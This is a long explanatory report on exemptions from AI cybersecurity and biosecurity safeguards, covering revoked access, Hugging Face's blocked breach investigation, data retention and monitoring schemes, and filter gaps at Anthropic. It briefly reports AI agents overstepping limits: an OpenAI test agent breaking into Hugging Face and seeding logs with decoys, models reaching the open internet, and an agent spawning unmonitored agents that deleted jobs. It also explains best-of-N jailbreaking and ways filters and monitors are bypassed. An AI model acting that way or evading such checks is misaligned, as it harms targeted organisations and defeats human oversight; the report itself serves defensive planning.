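A user can often set a blocked request aside while looking for the cause. Losing the whole exemption overnight is worse, as is discovering during an attack that one is needed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI withdrew Daybreak Blue from some approved users, and commercial models refused to help the AI company Hugging Face investigate a break-in. A US government order also led Anthropic to take two models offline for everyone, including users it had vetted.

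### The Daybreak Blue removals, August 2026

Three people described losing their access in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). The first had used trusted access for more than a month when it disappeared without an email or warning, and OpenAI's cybersecurity page showed them the verification form as if they had never filled it in. The second lost access on August 19, nine days after OpenAI expanded the programme. The third noticed the loss after a few weeks of normal use.

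In Codex, the second user got an error message that the Daybreak model was "not supported" with a ChatGPT account. That sounds like a login mistake, and someone could have spent hours checking settings that were correct. The same error appeared when the user tried to open old chats. OpenAI says that losing trusted access doesn't delete chats, but this user couldn't read them in Codex.

When the first user tried to get access back, support staff said a technical issue had affected "a limited number of users" and told the user to reapply. The user did, and got a message that either the identity check had failed or the account was ineligible. Support then said it couldn't reset the verification, restore the earlier result or change the new one. The third user exchanged more than 20 messages with an automated support system, turned on extra account security and verified again. Support finally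 said it could neither change the account's status nor explain it.

On its help page, OpenAI says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It calls this "our error" and apologises for the disruption. Users who received an email about it can reapply, but OpenAI reviews new applications under its current requirements and doesn't guarantee approval. The page doesn't give the number of people affected.

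It is unclear what OpenAI meant by "our error". The faulty process may have approved people who should have failed, in which case OpenAI was closing an overbroad exemption. Or the approvals may have been sound but recorded wrongly, so that honest users lost access they had earned. The first reading fits slightly better, because OpenAI mentions correcting the process before removing the access.

A rejection on the second attempt doesn't settle the question. The first user joined before the August expansion, and the rules may have changed since then. For example, OpenAI gave existing members until October 1 to add a hardware key, but new applicants need one before the identity check can start. Someone could therefore have qualified in July, followed every rule, and still been rejected in August. The second check could also have been wrong.

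### Hugging Face's blocked investigation, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July an automated agent, later traced to one of OpenAI's internal tests, broke into the company's systems and stayed active for about four days. It left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

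The responders first tried commercial models through APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of command-and-control systems. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no outside company was filtering the requests. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials also stayed on the company's own systems.

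Some reports gave GLM-5.2 a larger role. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) wrote for Fortune that the company used it to detect the attack. According to Hugging Face, a monitoring system had already detected the attack with the help of unnamed language models, and the company then used GLM-5.2 to analyse the logs. So the blocks interfered with finding out what the attacker had done, but apparently not with detecting the attack. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost before switching.

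### Whether an exemption would have helped

The disclosure doesn't name the commercial models. Both it and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) refer to them in the plural, while Forlini describes a single model from a leading US company. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony a Chinese open source GLM-5.2 AI model* mentions Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as examples of models with cybersecurity safeguards, but doesn't identify them as the ones Hugging Face tried.

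Hugging Face probably had no exemption from OpenAI at the time. In a statement dated July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the company into its trusted access programme, which would have been unnecessary if Hugging Face had already been a member. We can't tell from the statement whether Hugging Face had applied before the attack or whether it had approval from Anthropic.

Whether approval would have changed the outcome depends on the model:

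| Model the responders may have tried | Exemption available in mid-July | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus or Sonnet | CVP | Fewer blocks on dual-use material, though anything resembling a prohibited use could still trigger a filter |
| Claude Fable 5 | None through the CVP | No change until the team switched to Opus or Sonnet |
| GPT-5.5 | Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer blocks, though the model itself could refuse |
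| GPT-5.6 Sol | Trusted Access for Cyber, but it is unclear whether it relaxed this model's filters before August | Uncertain |

Defenders could seek an exemption through OpenAI's trusted access programme or the CVP, both of which had been open for months. TechRadar leaves out the trusted access programme when it describes GPT-5.6 Sol's protections as meant to stop hacking-related work "of any kind". When OpenAI launched that programme, it warned that its safeguards might affect security professionals while it adjusted them.

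If Hugging Face had applied to either programme on the first day of the four-day attack, it might have got access in time, but it couldn't have relied on that. AppSec Santa's approval took about three and a half hours in May, and Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. OpenAI says that its identity check may be quick but that the timing depends on a wider review and on setting up the access.

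Approval might not have fully solved the problem. In September, Anthropic was still telling approved customers that command-and-control infrastructure would stay blocked. A filter given thousands of raw attack commands may not distinguish between reading the traces of such a system and building one.

The remaining blocks would also tend to fall on the events responders most need to see. Suppose an exemption lets through 99% of the log, and the filter blocks the 170 or so events that look most dangerous. The responders would have a nearly complete timeline, with gaps where the attacker ran an exploit or took control of a machine. For this kind of work, the share of requests that get through is a poor measure of the exemption's usefulness.

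### What people concluded from the case

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the case to argue against restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle "without issue". He said the restrictions made the United States less competitive and had "impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their account flagged. He said open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest, but his complaint matches what the responders had just experienced.

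The strongest part of Sacks's argument is that a filter achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable model without one. Whether that applies depends on how far open models lag behind. Forlini cites reports that GLM-5.2, an open model, was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If so, strict filters on those two models hindered defenders a lot without denying attackers much. The argument is weaker for the more capable models of the time, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because no open model matched them.

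Hugging Face didn't go as far as Sacks. It wrote in its disclosure that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing on its feedback to the providers. *When guardrails go wrong*, a commentary published by DeepLearning.AI, similarly argued that models should refuse some requests, such as those for help with clearly criminal acts, but that the refusal to read Hugging Face's logs was a mistake.

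Mogull recalls in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* that the attacker was still unknown when the discussion turned into a fight over whether American safeguards were hindering defenders. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion while running without the filters used in its public products. The case is therefore also evidence of what capable models may do without those filters, which makes it an odd argument for removing them for everyone. An exemption that works for responders would address Hugging Face's complaint without going that far.

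Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, doubts that organisations should rely on exemptions in an emergency. Lee wrote in an article for SANS that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote and hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, recommends testing an open-weight model before an attack. Lee's rule is right for a company that first applies for an exemption on the day of an attack, but too strict for one that already has an exemption and has tested it on real malware, because that exemption may be quicker to use than a local model.

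### The June 2026 shutdown

A month before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for all users. The US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals on national security and export control grounds. JavaGuide's *Claude Fable 5 Banned While GLM‑5.2 Opens to All Users* describes the order as covering foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough. Anthropic probably had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

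Accounts differ on what prompted the order. Forlini attributes it to reports of a jailbreak that got past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Goniomma's newsletter *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting at third hand, ties the order to SK Telecom, a South Korean company with access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. US officials had raised concerns about the company's alleged links to China. Both accounts could be true, since the order covered two models with different users.

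If the SK Telecom account is right, doubts about one vetted partner contributed to an outage for all the others. However well an organisation protects its keys and supervises its staff, it can't control whom else the provider approves.

Access came back in stages. On June 26, about two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 returned with its stricter cybersecurity filter. Being vetted seems to have helped some organisations get Mythos 5 back early, though it didn't protect them from the shutdown.

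The CVP's members were less exposed because their exemption applied to Opus and Sonnet models, which the order didn't cover, so they could presumably keep working. That was lucky, and members are somewhat more exposed now that the current tiers include Mythos. A team that builds its work around Mythos should check occasionally that Opus can still do the essential parts.

### Which preparations would have helped

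The three cases had different causes, so most precautions would have helped in only one or two of them:

| Precaution | August removals | Hugging Face | June shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Time to save work and switch tools | No use, since there was no access to lose | Useful only if the order had allowed time |
| Grace period | Uninterrupted work during a second check | No use | Not Anthropic's decision |
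| Appeal | A possible remedy for users with valid approvals | Probably too slow | No use, since Anthropic couldn't overrule the government |
| Approval before an incident | The users already had it | Possibly fewer blocks | No protection, though possibly earlier restoration |
| Tested substitute model | Work continues | A faster switch | Work continues |

The substitute is the only measure that would have helped every time, and the only one a customer can arrange without the provider's agreement.

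A second American provider is a reasonable backup for a lost account, but it may have similar filters, as Hugging Face seems to have found. A government order may restrict it too, since officials also had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 Sol that June. A model on the organisation's own machines avoids both problems, because nobody else can switch it off.

Running such a model is hard for a small organisation. Goniomma puts GLM-5.2 at about 750 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and says running it locally is still out of reach for most people. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs about 375 gigabytes of memory just to load. A commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure asked what a company with few graphics processors should do, and another replied that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, were enough. A hospital could also rent private servers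 or share a setup with other hospitals, though the attacker's data would then leave the hospital's building.

A Chinese model also carries legal risk. TechRadar noted in July that the US government was considering wider restrictions on such models. A downloaded copy would keep working after a ban, but a hospital or government contractor might no longer be allowed to use it. It makes sense to ask lawyers about this before an attack.

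The organisation should test the substitute on logs from an old incident it already understands. Clean test data isn't enough, because real logs can contain misleading material. According to SANS, the attacking agent had filled Hugging Face's log with its own monologues and with scattered benchmark code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell the benchmark code from real rootkits. A model that never refuses is of little use if it mistakes every decoy for a real break-in. Goniomma also relays one user's complaint that GLM-5.2 can't process images, so responders would need another tool for screenshots.

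### Getting approval before it is needed

After the July incident, OpenAI urged defenders to apply for trusted access straight away. This is good advice for defensive work, since the lower tiers require relatively little and applicants who never use their approval lose little more than the price of the plan and the time spent applying.

The hospital from the earlier examples should get Defense Access, set it up and test it before an emergency. It should also work out who can change the settings at a weekend. If the only person who can do so is on holiday when an attack starts, the hospital may be unable to use its approval until they get back.

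Many companies bring in forensic specialists after a break-in, as Hugging Face did. The hospital should also ask whether its chosen firm has the separate CVP approval for client work. Without that approval, the specialists could arrive with a fully exempt account that they are not allowed to use on the hospital's files.

Individual Daybreak members can also lose their approval if their subscription no longer qualifies or if they turn off the required account security. Fixing the problem doesn't restore access automatically, and a member who lost it over account security has to verify their identity again. Someone who loses their login methods but has kept a recovery key still has to wait 48 hours, half as long as the Hugging Face attack lasted. An incident plan should therefore name at least two people with working access.

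### Notice, grace periods and appeals

OpenAI gives notice of planned changes, such as the hardware-key deadline and the retirement of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The first forum user reported no such notice in August. A company can't always warn users, because a warning could give a suspected attacker time to finish an attack. But it can give the reason when it removes access, and an error message that pointed to the account's status would have spared the Codex user some confusion.

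A grace period lets all users, including any malicious ones, keep their access while the company checks them again. As an invented example, suppose a faulty check has approved 1,000 people, 10 of them malicious, and a new review takes two days per person. If the company removes everyone at once, the 990 honest users lose a total of 1,980 days of access. If it instead gives everyone 14 days to pass the new check, the malicious users gain at most 140 days. The grace period saves honest users about 14 days of access for each day it gives malicious users. If 100 of the 1,000 are malicious, the totals are 1,800 and 1,400 days, a ratio of about 1.3, and the grace period looks much less attractive.

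Blue access made almost no difference in OpenAI's August test of advanced attack requests, so two more weeks of it would probably have given an attacker little extra help with that kind of work. This is a fair argument for leaving the affected accounts running, perhaps with closer monitoring, while OpenAI rechecked them. It wouldn't apply to Daybreak Red, whose newer specialised model completed nearly all of the same requests. It also wouldn't apply if OpenAI had signs of actual misuse, but OpenAI mentioned none in its statement.

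A grace period doesn't help honest users who then fail the new check. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of honest people, about 50 of the 990 still lose their access. They need an appeal, in which someone reviews whether the company was right to take the access away. A new application only determines whether they qualify under today's rules. The August users could apply again, but the support staff they reached had no power to review the original decision.

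OpenAI's nearest equivalent is an instruction to reply to the reverification email with details if the process fails. This could work if somebody with authority reads the replies. But the first forum user reported getting no email when the access disappeared, so they had nothing to reply to unless one arrived later. It would be better to give a named team the original approval record, the power to restore the user's access, and a deadline for answering. The team wouldn't have to reveal how the checks work, only whether the original approval was valid and which requirement the person no longer meets.

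## Supervising exempted use and finding exemptions that reach too far

A company can revoke a user's access for misuse only if it notices the misuse, which is harder once it has relaxed the filter that would have flagged the request. Other controls have to make up for that. In 2024, while planning its biological-weapons filters, Anthropic described vetting partners as a "compensating control" for the safeguards it would adjust for them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risks, now lists access controls for exempted users among the protections the company plans to maintain or improve.

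### What each control can catch

Vetting only shows what applicants were like when they applied. The companies use other controls to supervise what happens afterwards:

| Control | What it can catch or stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts and answers | Patterns spread over many requests; old misuse that nobody suspected at the time | Anything the company has already deleted |
| Automated flags | Requests that resemble known misuse | Misuse that looks like the approved work |
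| Human review | False alarms, and misuse that depends on context | Whatever the automated system didn't flag |
| Short-lived credentials | A thief who uses a stolen credential after it expires | A thief who acts quickly |
| Hardware keys | Logins with a stolen password | An approved user with bad intentions |
| List of permitted network addresses | Requests from a thief's own computer | Requests from inside the approved network |
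| Ban on passing access to customers | Unvetted users, if the firm obeys | A firm that quietly resells its access |
| Power to narrow or withdraw access | Further misuse by someone the company has caught | Everyone it hasn't caught |

Automated flags work less well on exempted users than on the public because approved security work resembles misuse. A monitor that reacts to exploit code, for example, will repeatedly flag a penetration tester's normal work. A change in behaviour can be a better sign of misuse. If a hospital that normally asks about malware starts asking how to get past a bank's login page, somebody may have stolen its account.

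People can read only a small share of what a monitor flags. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary on the risk report Anthropic published in August, describes how the company monitors the AI agents its own staff use. A second automated stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and people then read around 50 cases a week. In two cases, that stage also discarded most of the genuine problems. Anthropic built this system to find misbehaving agents, not malicious customers, but anyone who reviews exempted users also has to choose between reading more false alarms and missing more misuse.

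Stored records let a company search for a problem that nobody had foreseen when the requests came in. After some of its models reached the open internet during test runs, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for more cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### Stolen accounts and keys

An exempted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company saw in 2026 involved credentials stolen from business customers. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that criminals get accounts through resale markets, and that a compromised account can keep its owner's trusted status.

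Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. On average, a seven-day API key copied at a random moment has three and a half days left, while a one-hour credential has 30 minutes. When Anthropic ends API keys and requires phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access on December 15, leaked keys and stolen passwords should become much less useful. The change won't do much about malware that stays on the customer's server, because the malware can get a new credential whenever the old one expires.

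OpenAI's hardware-key rule makes an individual's account harder to steal or sell. In July, as Mitchell reported, the company gave members until September 1 to register a key or return to ordinary access. It later moved the deadline to October 1. A dishonest member could still mail the key to a buyer, or log in on a computer the buyer controls, but neither is as easy as selling a password to hundreds of people.

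The two companies' network rules address different risks. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from listed internet addresses, so a thief who copies a key also needs a way into the customer's network. The "outbound network controls" that Anthropic requires for its higher tiers limit what the customer's own computers can connect to. They could stop an agent from attacking the wrong company's server or malware from sending out stolen files, but they wouldn't prevent a thief from using a copied key elsewhere.

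### An approved firm's customers

When a firm builds an exempted model into a product, the prompts come from customers the AI company has not vetted. OpenAI therefore prohibits reselling Daybreak access, embedding it in products or passing it to outsiders in any other way. It directs firms that want to serve customers to a separate Daybreak Partner Program.

Anthropic allows some client work and some defensive products, but it reviews each case separately and aims to decide in about a week. A defensive product must have data storage turned on. Anthropic can remove a firm from the CVP if the firm serves customers without this approval. Independent bug bounty research counts as internal use, even though the software belongs to someone else, as long as researchers follow the scheme's rules and aren't working for a client.

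Firms on Anthropic's Team plan can't restrict CVP access to internal work, so Anthropic tells them not to serve customers from that account until Anthropic has approved the service. In Claude Console, a firm can keep its customer traffic in a separate workspace that doesn't have the exemption.

Neither AI company can easily detect a breach of these rules. A firm that resells access sends its customers' prompts with its own credentials, so every request appears to come from the firm. The AI company might notice an odd mix of targets, languages or working hours, but a testing firm with clients in several countries can show a similar mix without reselling access.

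### Why reviewers want records

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default stored business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days when they use its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. Customers that had zero data retention (ZDR) with earlier models had to give it up to use the new ones, though Anthropic has since made exceptions.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system needs stored records to detect 300 nearly identical prompts from one account, because if it deletes each request after answering it, it can only check one borderline prompt at a time.

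Some attacks also look harmless when split into separate requests. An extortion gang might ask for help with a login script in one session, file compression in another and a polite business letter in a third, perhaps from different accounts. Anthropic says it needs to analyse such requests together to recognise the campaign.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and they can't alter the log of who looked. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

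### Why security teams don't want to hand them over

A penetration tester's session may contain a client's unpatched flaws, its passwords and a map of its network. If the AI company keeps a copy, thieves have a second place to steal them from. Hugging Face valued keeping the attacker's data on its own systems during its July investigation, and Crowdfense keeps unknown vulnerabilities away from cloud models for similar reasons.

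Regulated organisations also face rules on who may read some of their information. The hospital's malware sample might include patient records. The hospital's analyst may have permission to see them, but a reviewer at Anthropic probably doesn't. Businesses also told Anthropic that when they add a company that stores their data, they have to notify all their customers and update contracts.

Anthropic lets some organisations combine the CVP with ZDR. If an organisation already has a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models, it can use every model in the programme for internal work without Anthropic storing anything. This leaves less supervision than any other arrangement in the programme, because the filters are weaker and there is no record to search later. The remaining live filters check only the current request, so they can't reconstruct a month of activity.

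OpenAI warns developers that some API features may keep the data they need to work, even on an account with ZDR. A security team should check whether the features it uses do this before it sends anything sensitive.

### Two ways of monitoring without keeping the data

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a system that looks for patterns across requests while leaving the content out of the company's hands.

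Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) lets customers store the records in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate it. Customers can choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills for the storage.

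In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing checks for zero data retention customers looked at each interaction separately. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks at related interactions together. The system then sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI says its staff never see the content, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

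| Arrangement | Where the content is kept | Patterns across requests | Who gets the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | The AI company doesn't keep it | Not visible | The AI company, about single requests only |
| Anthropic's 30-day storage | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Visible | Anthropic |
| EFS | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | Visible | The customer |
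| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI doesn't keep it | Visible | OpenAI, without the content |

EFS should work well when an outsider has stolen a customer's key. If the hospital gets a warning about exploit development on a Sunday night, its security team can quickly find out whether anyone there was working. EFS is much weaker when the attacker is the customer itself or the person who receives the warnings. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a warning.

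With Private Safety Processing, the warning goes to OpenAI, so a dishonest customer can't ignore it. But OpenAI has to judge the warning without reading the conversation. A red team's ordinary work could look alarming from a short signal, so OpenAI may have to ask the customer for an explanation or risk suspending a legitimate user.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI's system seems to be further along. The company was testing it with early customers in August and, according to Collab365's *OpenAI keeps Zero Data Retention while expanding safety checks*, planned a wider rollout and a technical paper for September. OpenAI now lists it as an option in its API documentation. Customers who can't get GPT-6 Cyber to work in a ZDR project should check that they have set up this system.

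EFS is not yet generally available, according to Anthropic's current CVP instructions, although the company had aimed to release it broadly in the fall. For now, eligible customers can use Fable models with ZDR for internal applications under Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The live filters still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the option if it finds misuse.

### The contractors whose traffic skipped the filters

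The largest known case of an overbroad exemption happened at Anthropic. From May 2025, when the company introduced its biological-weapons filters, until April 2026, the filters didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. These details come from the risk report Anthropic published on August 14, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

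About 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each on average. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", apparently its term for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. In a footnote, it added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

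Nobody seems to have decided that the contractors should be exempt. Their traffic carried a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use and that turned off the blocking. It also turned off the logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Anthropic could investigate afterwards only because the raw transcripts still existed. If the platforms had used zero data retention, it would have had nothing to search.

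Neither The Next Web nor thezvi explains how Anthropic noticed the gap. It closed in the same month that the company received a tip about another problem on the same platforms. The tip may have led to a wider check, but that is a guess.

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

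| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

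That conclusion is plausible, but the review was least thorough for red-teaming, where a malicious contractor could most easily hide. Red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their job, and Anthropic named red-teaming as the role an attacker might take. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The result also depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises this kind of misuse, and The Next Web gives no error rate for it.

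The argument about short conversations isn't decisive either. Thezvi points out that someone developing a weapon might be stuck on only one or two problems, and a single exchange could solve one. Once they have a good answer, they have no reason to continue the conversation.

When Anthropic published its first risk report in February, the filters were still off, and it hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its risk rating for that period from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Thezvi thinks these undiscovered issues are the right thing to worry about, and was struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect.

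The filters have covered the contractors' traffic since April. Anthropic has also extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It took these steps in response to incidents in test runs, but they address a similar weakness.

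Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that all AI developers account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" and control what employees and contractors can do with them. The recommendation is for AI that can automate much of the research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. The contractors' case suggests that developers need these controls earlier, as soon as they have filters that someone would want to avoid.

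### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic checked a tip it received from outside the company in April 2026 and found that a small number of people working for data-labelling vendors had used a security flaw to get an API key, according to The Next Web. They used the key to access models that weren't part of their assigned work, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use without the filters that block biological-weapons requests.

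Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of them. The Next Web reported that nobody took the model itself, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Thezvi agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have been working on biological weapons, and was more concerned that someone might have collected the model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic learned of this case from a tip, although in 2025 it had cited its efforts to detect leaked keys as one reason to think abuse of exempted access was unlikely.

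### Why nobody complains

The contractors saw ordinary answers, so they could not have known that a filter should have stopped some of their questions. By contrast, users filed more than 30 complaints about blocks in Claude Code in April 2026, the month Anthropic closed the gap.

The filter's own statistics don't show when an exemption reaches too far. Suppose a company tracks the share of checked requests that its filter blocks, and investigates whenever that share changes. Requests that skip the filter aren't counted, so the share can look normal even if they make up half the traffic.

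Attacks on the filter don't measure its coverage either. In Anthropic's public challenge, people tried to get prompts past a filter that was definitely on. Thezvi suspects that many people who claim to have beaten the filters may have found a route that avoids them rather than a jailbreak. A company that hears such a claim should therefore first ask which product and account the person used.

Sometimes a company discovers a gap in its monitoring only because something else goes wrong. Thezvi describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use wasn't monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and weren't monitored either. Anthropic discovered them because the agent deleted a number of unrelated jobs, apparently by accident, so a more careful agent might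 have gone unnoticed for longer.

The Mythos tip shows that people sometimes report excessive access. But those contractors had used a key they weren't supposed to have, and anyone who heard about it could recognise that as wrong. The other contractors were doing their jobs on the platform their employers had told them to use.

### Comparing approvals with unfiltered traffic

Complaints won't reveal an overbroad exemption, so a company has to look for one. It can do this with an inventory check, which compares a list of every current approval with a list of every source of traffic that reached a model without the usual filters. The list of approvals includes the workspace or project for each one, the filters it relaxes and its end date.

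| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | As intended | Possible false blocks |
| Not approved | Overbroad exemption | As intended |

The second list is harder to make. If the company builds it from the filter's logs, it will leave out traffic like the contractors', because the flag that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. A safer method is to start with every request the models answered, remove those that the filter checked or a named approval covers, and account for the rest.

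The contractors' 133 million exchanges over eleven months come to about 400,000 a day. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that the company's models answer a billion requests a day:

1,000,000,000 answered − 990,000,000 checked − 9,600,000 approved as exempt = 400,000 unexplained

The gap is only 0.04% of the total, so a company that ignores differences below 0.1% would miss it. Sorting the requests by source makes it obvious, because one platform would have 400,000 answers and no filter checks. Even a monthly comparison would have helped, since a gap that opened at a random point in the month would last about 15 days on average before the comparison revealed it, or some 6 million exchanges at the contractors' rate.

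The company can also test every route to the model, including staff tools, contractor platforms and cloud services, by sending a request that the filter should block. If a workspace is exempted, the company should also test a neighbouring workspace without the exemption, to check that the exemption hasn't spread. These tests show whether the filter works on each route, which a count of checked requests can't show. But they cover only the routes that the company thinks to include. Anthropic left its feedback platforms out of its February risk report, so it might easily have left them out of a test too.

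The comparison also assumes that the approvals are correct. If OpenAI's verification error in the summer let in people who should have failed, their names would have been on both lists and the comparison would have missed them. It would miss a thief using an approved red team's account for the same reason.

Customers can do a smaller version of this themselves. Suppose the hospital finds that 12 people have the role that includes Defense Access, but its security team has only 9 members. Of the other three, two have moved to billing and one has left. Anthropic advises customers to treat these grants like any other privileged access and to keep each one in its own workspace, role or cloud account, which makes the extra names easier to find. The hospital should also list the programs that use the exempted workspace, since a chatbot for patients could end up there if a developer copies the wrong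 settings.

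## Exemptions for researchers who test the models themselves

Security teams want an exempted model to help with their work, while researchers who test models want to learn about the model itself, such as whether it could write a working virus or whether a criminal could trick it into doing so. They need the filters off to find out what the model is able to write. Testing whether a criminal could get past the filters requires leaving them on, and the researchers also need some assurance that they won't lose their accounts for attacking the filters.

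### Filters off to measure skill, filters on to test the filters

A tester who leaves the filters on can mistake a blocked task for one the model can't do. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, its successor can complete 80, and the same filter stops nine in ten attempts by each. The tester would see about 6 successes from the old model and 8 from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The company needs the real figures to decide how strong its safeguards should be, because a criminal with a good jailbreak would be able to use the new model for all 80 tasks.

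Companies lower the safeguards by different amounts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company switched off the filters and its usual monitoring but kept the model's safety training. The company also sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. A model with safety training may refuse a task it could do, so the two kinds of test can give different results for the same skill.

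Researchers who test a model's safeguards need its filters left on. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique for generating jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI has voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An independent researcher who tried something similar from an ordinary account would look like an attacker, because they would send hundreds of near-identical prompts.

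### The forms of permission

| Arrangement | What the researcher gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced-safeguard access | A model with filters off or refusals reduced, sometimes before its release | The company chooses the testers |
| Researcher access programme | Free credits, or deeper access to a released model | The company decides who gets in |
| Bug bounty | Payment for reporting flaws | Often covers only ordinary security flaws |
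| Safe harbour | A promise not to sue or penalise researchers who follow set rules | Doesn't turn off any filter |

A small group of evaluators gets access to models with reduced safeguards, including AISI and Irregular, a security company that runs tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI. A firm can join the CVP with ordinary evidence of security work, but that evidence alone doesn't qualify it as an evaluator. Outside reviewers may also get records. After some of its tests went wrong in 2026, Anthropic discussed giving METR, an independent evaluation organisation, all the transcripts and some access to the models involved.

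In the safe harbour clause of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in its websites and apps in good faith. But the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address, but this policy gives the researchers who find them no legal promise. The safe harbour clause doesn't mention account suspensions.

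### What researchers asked for in 2024

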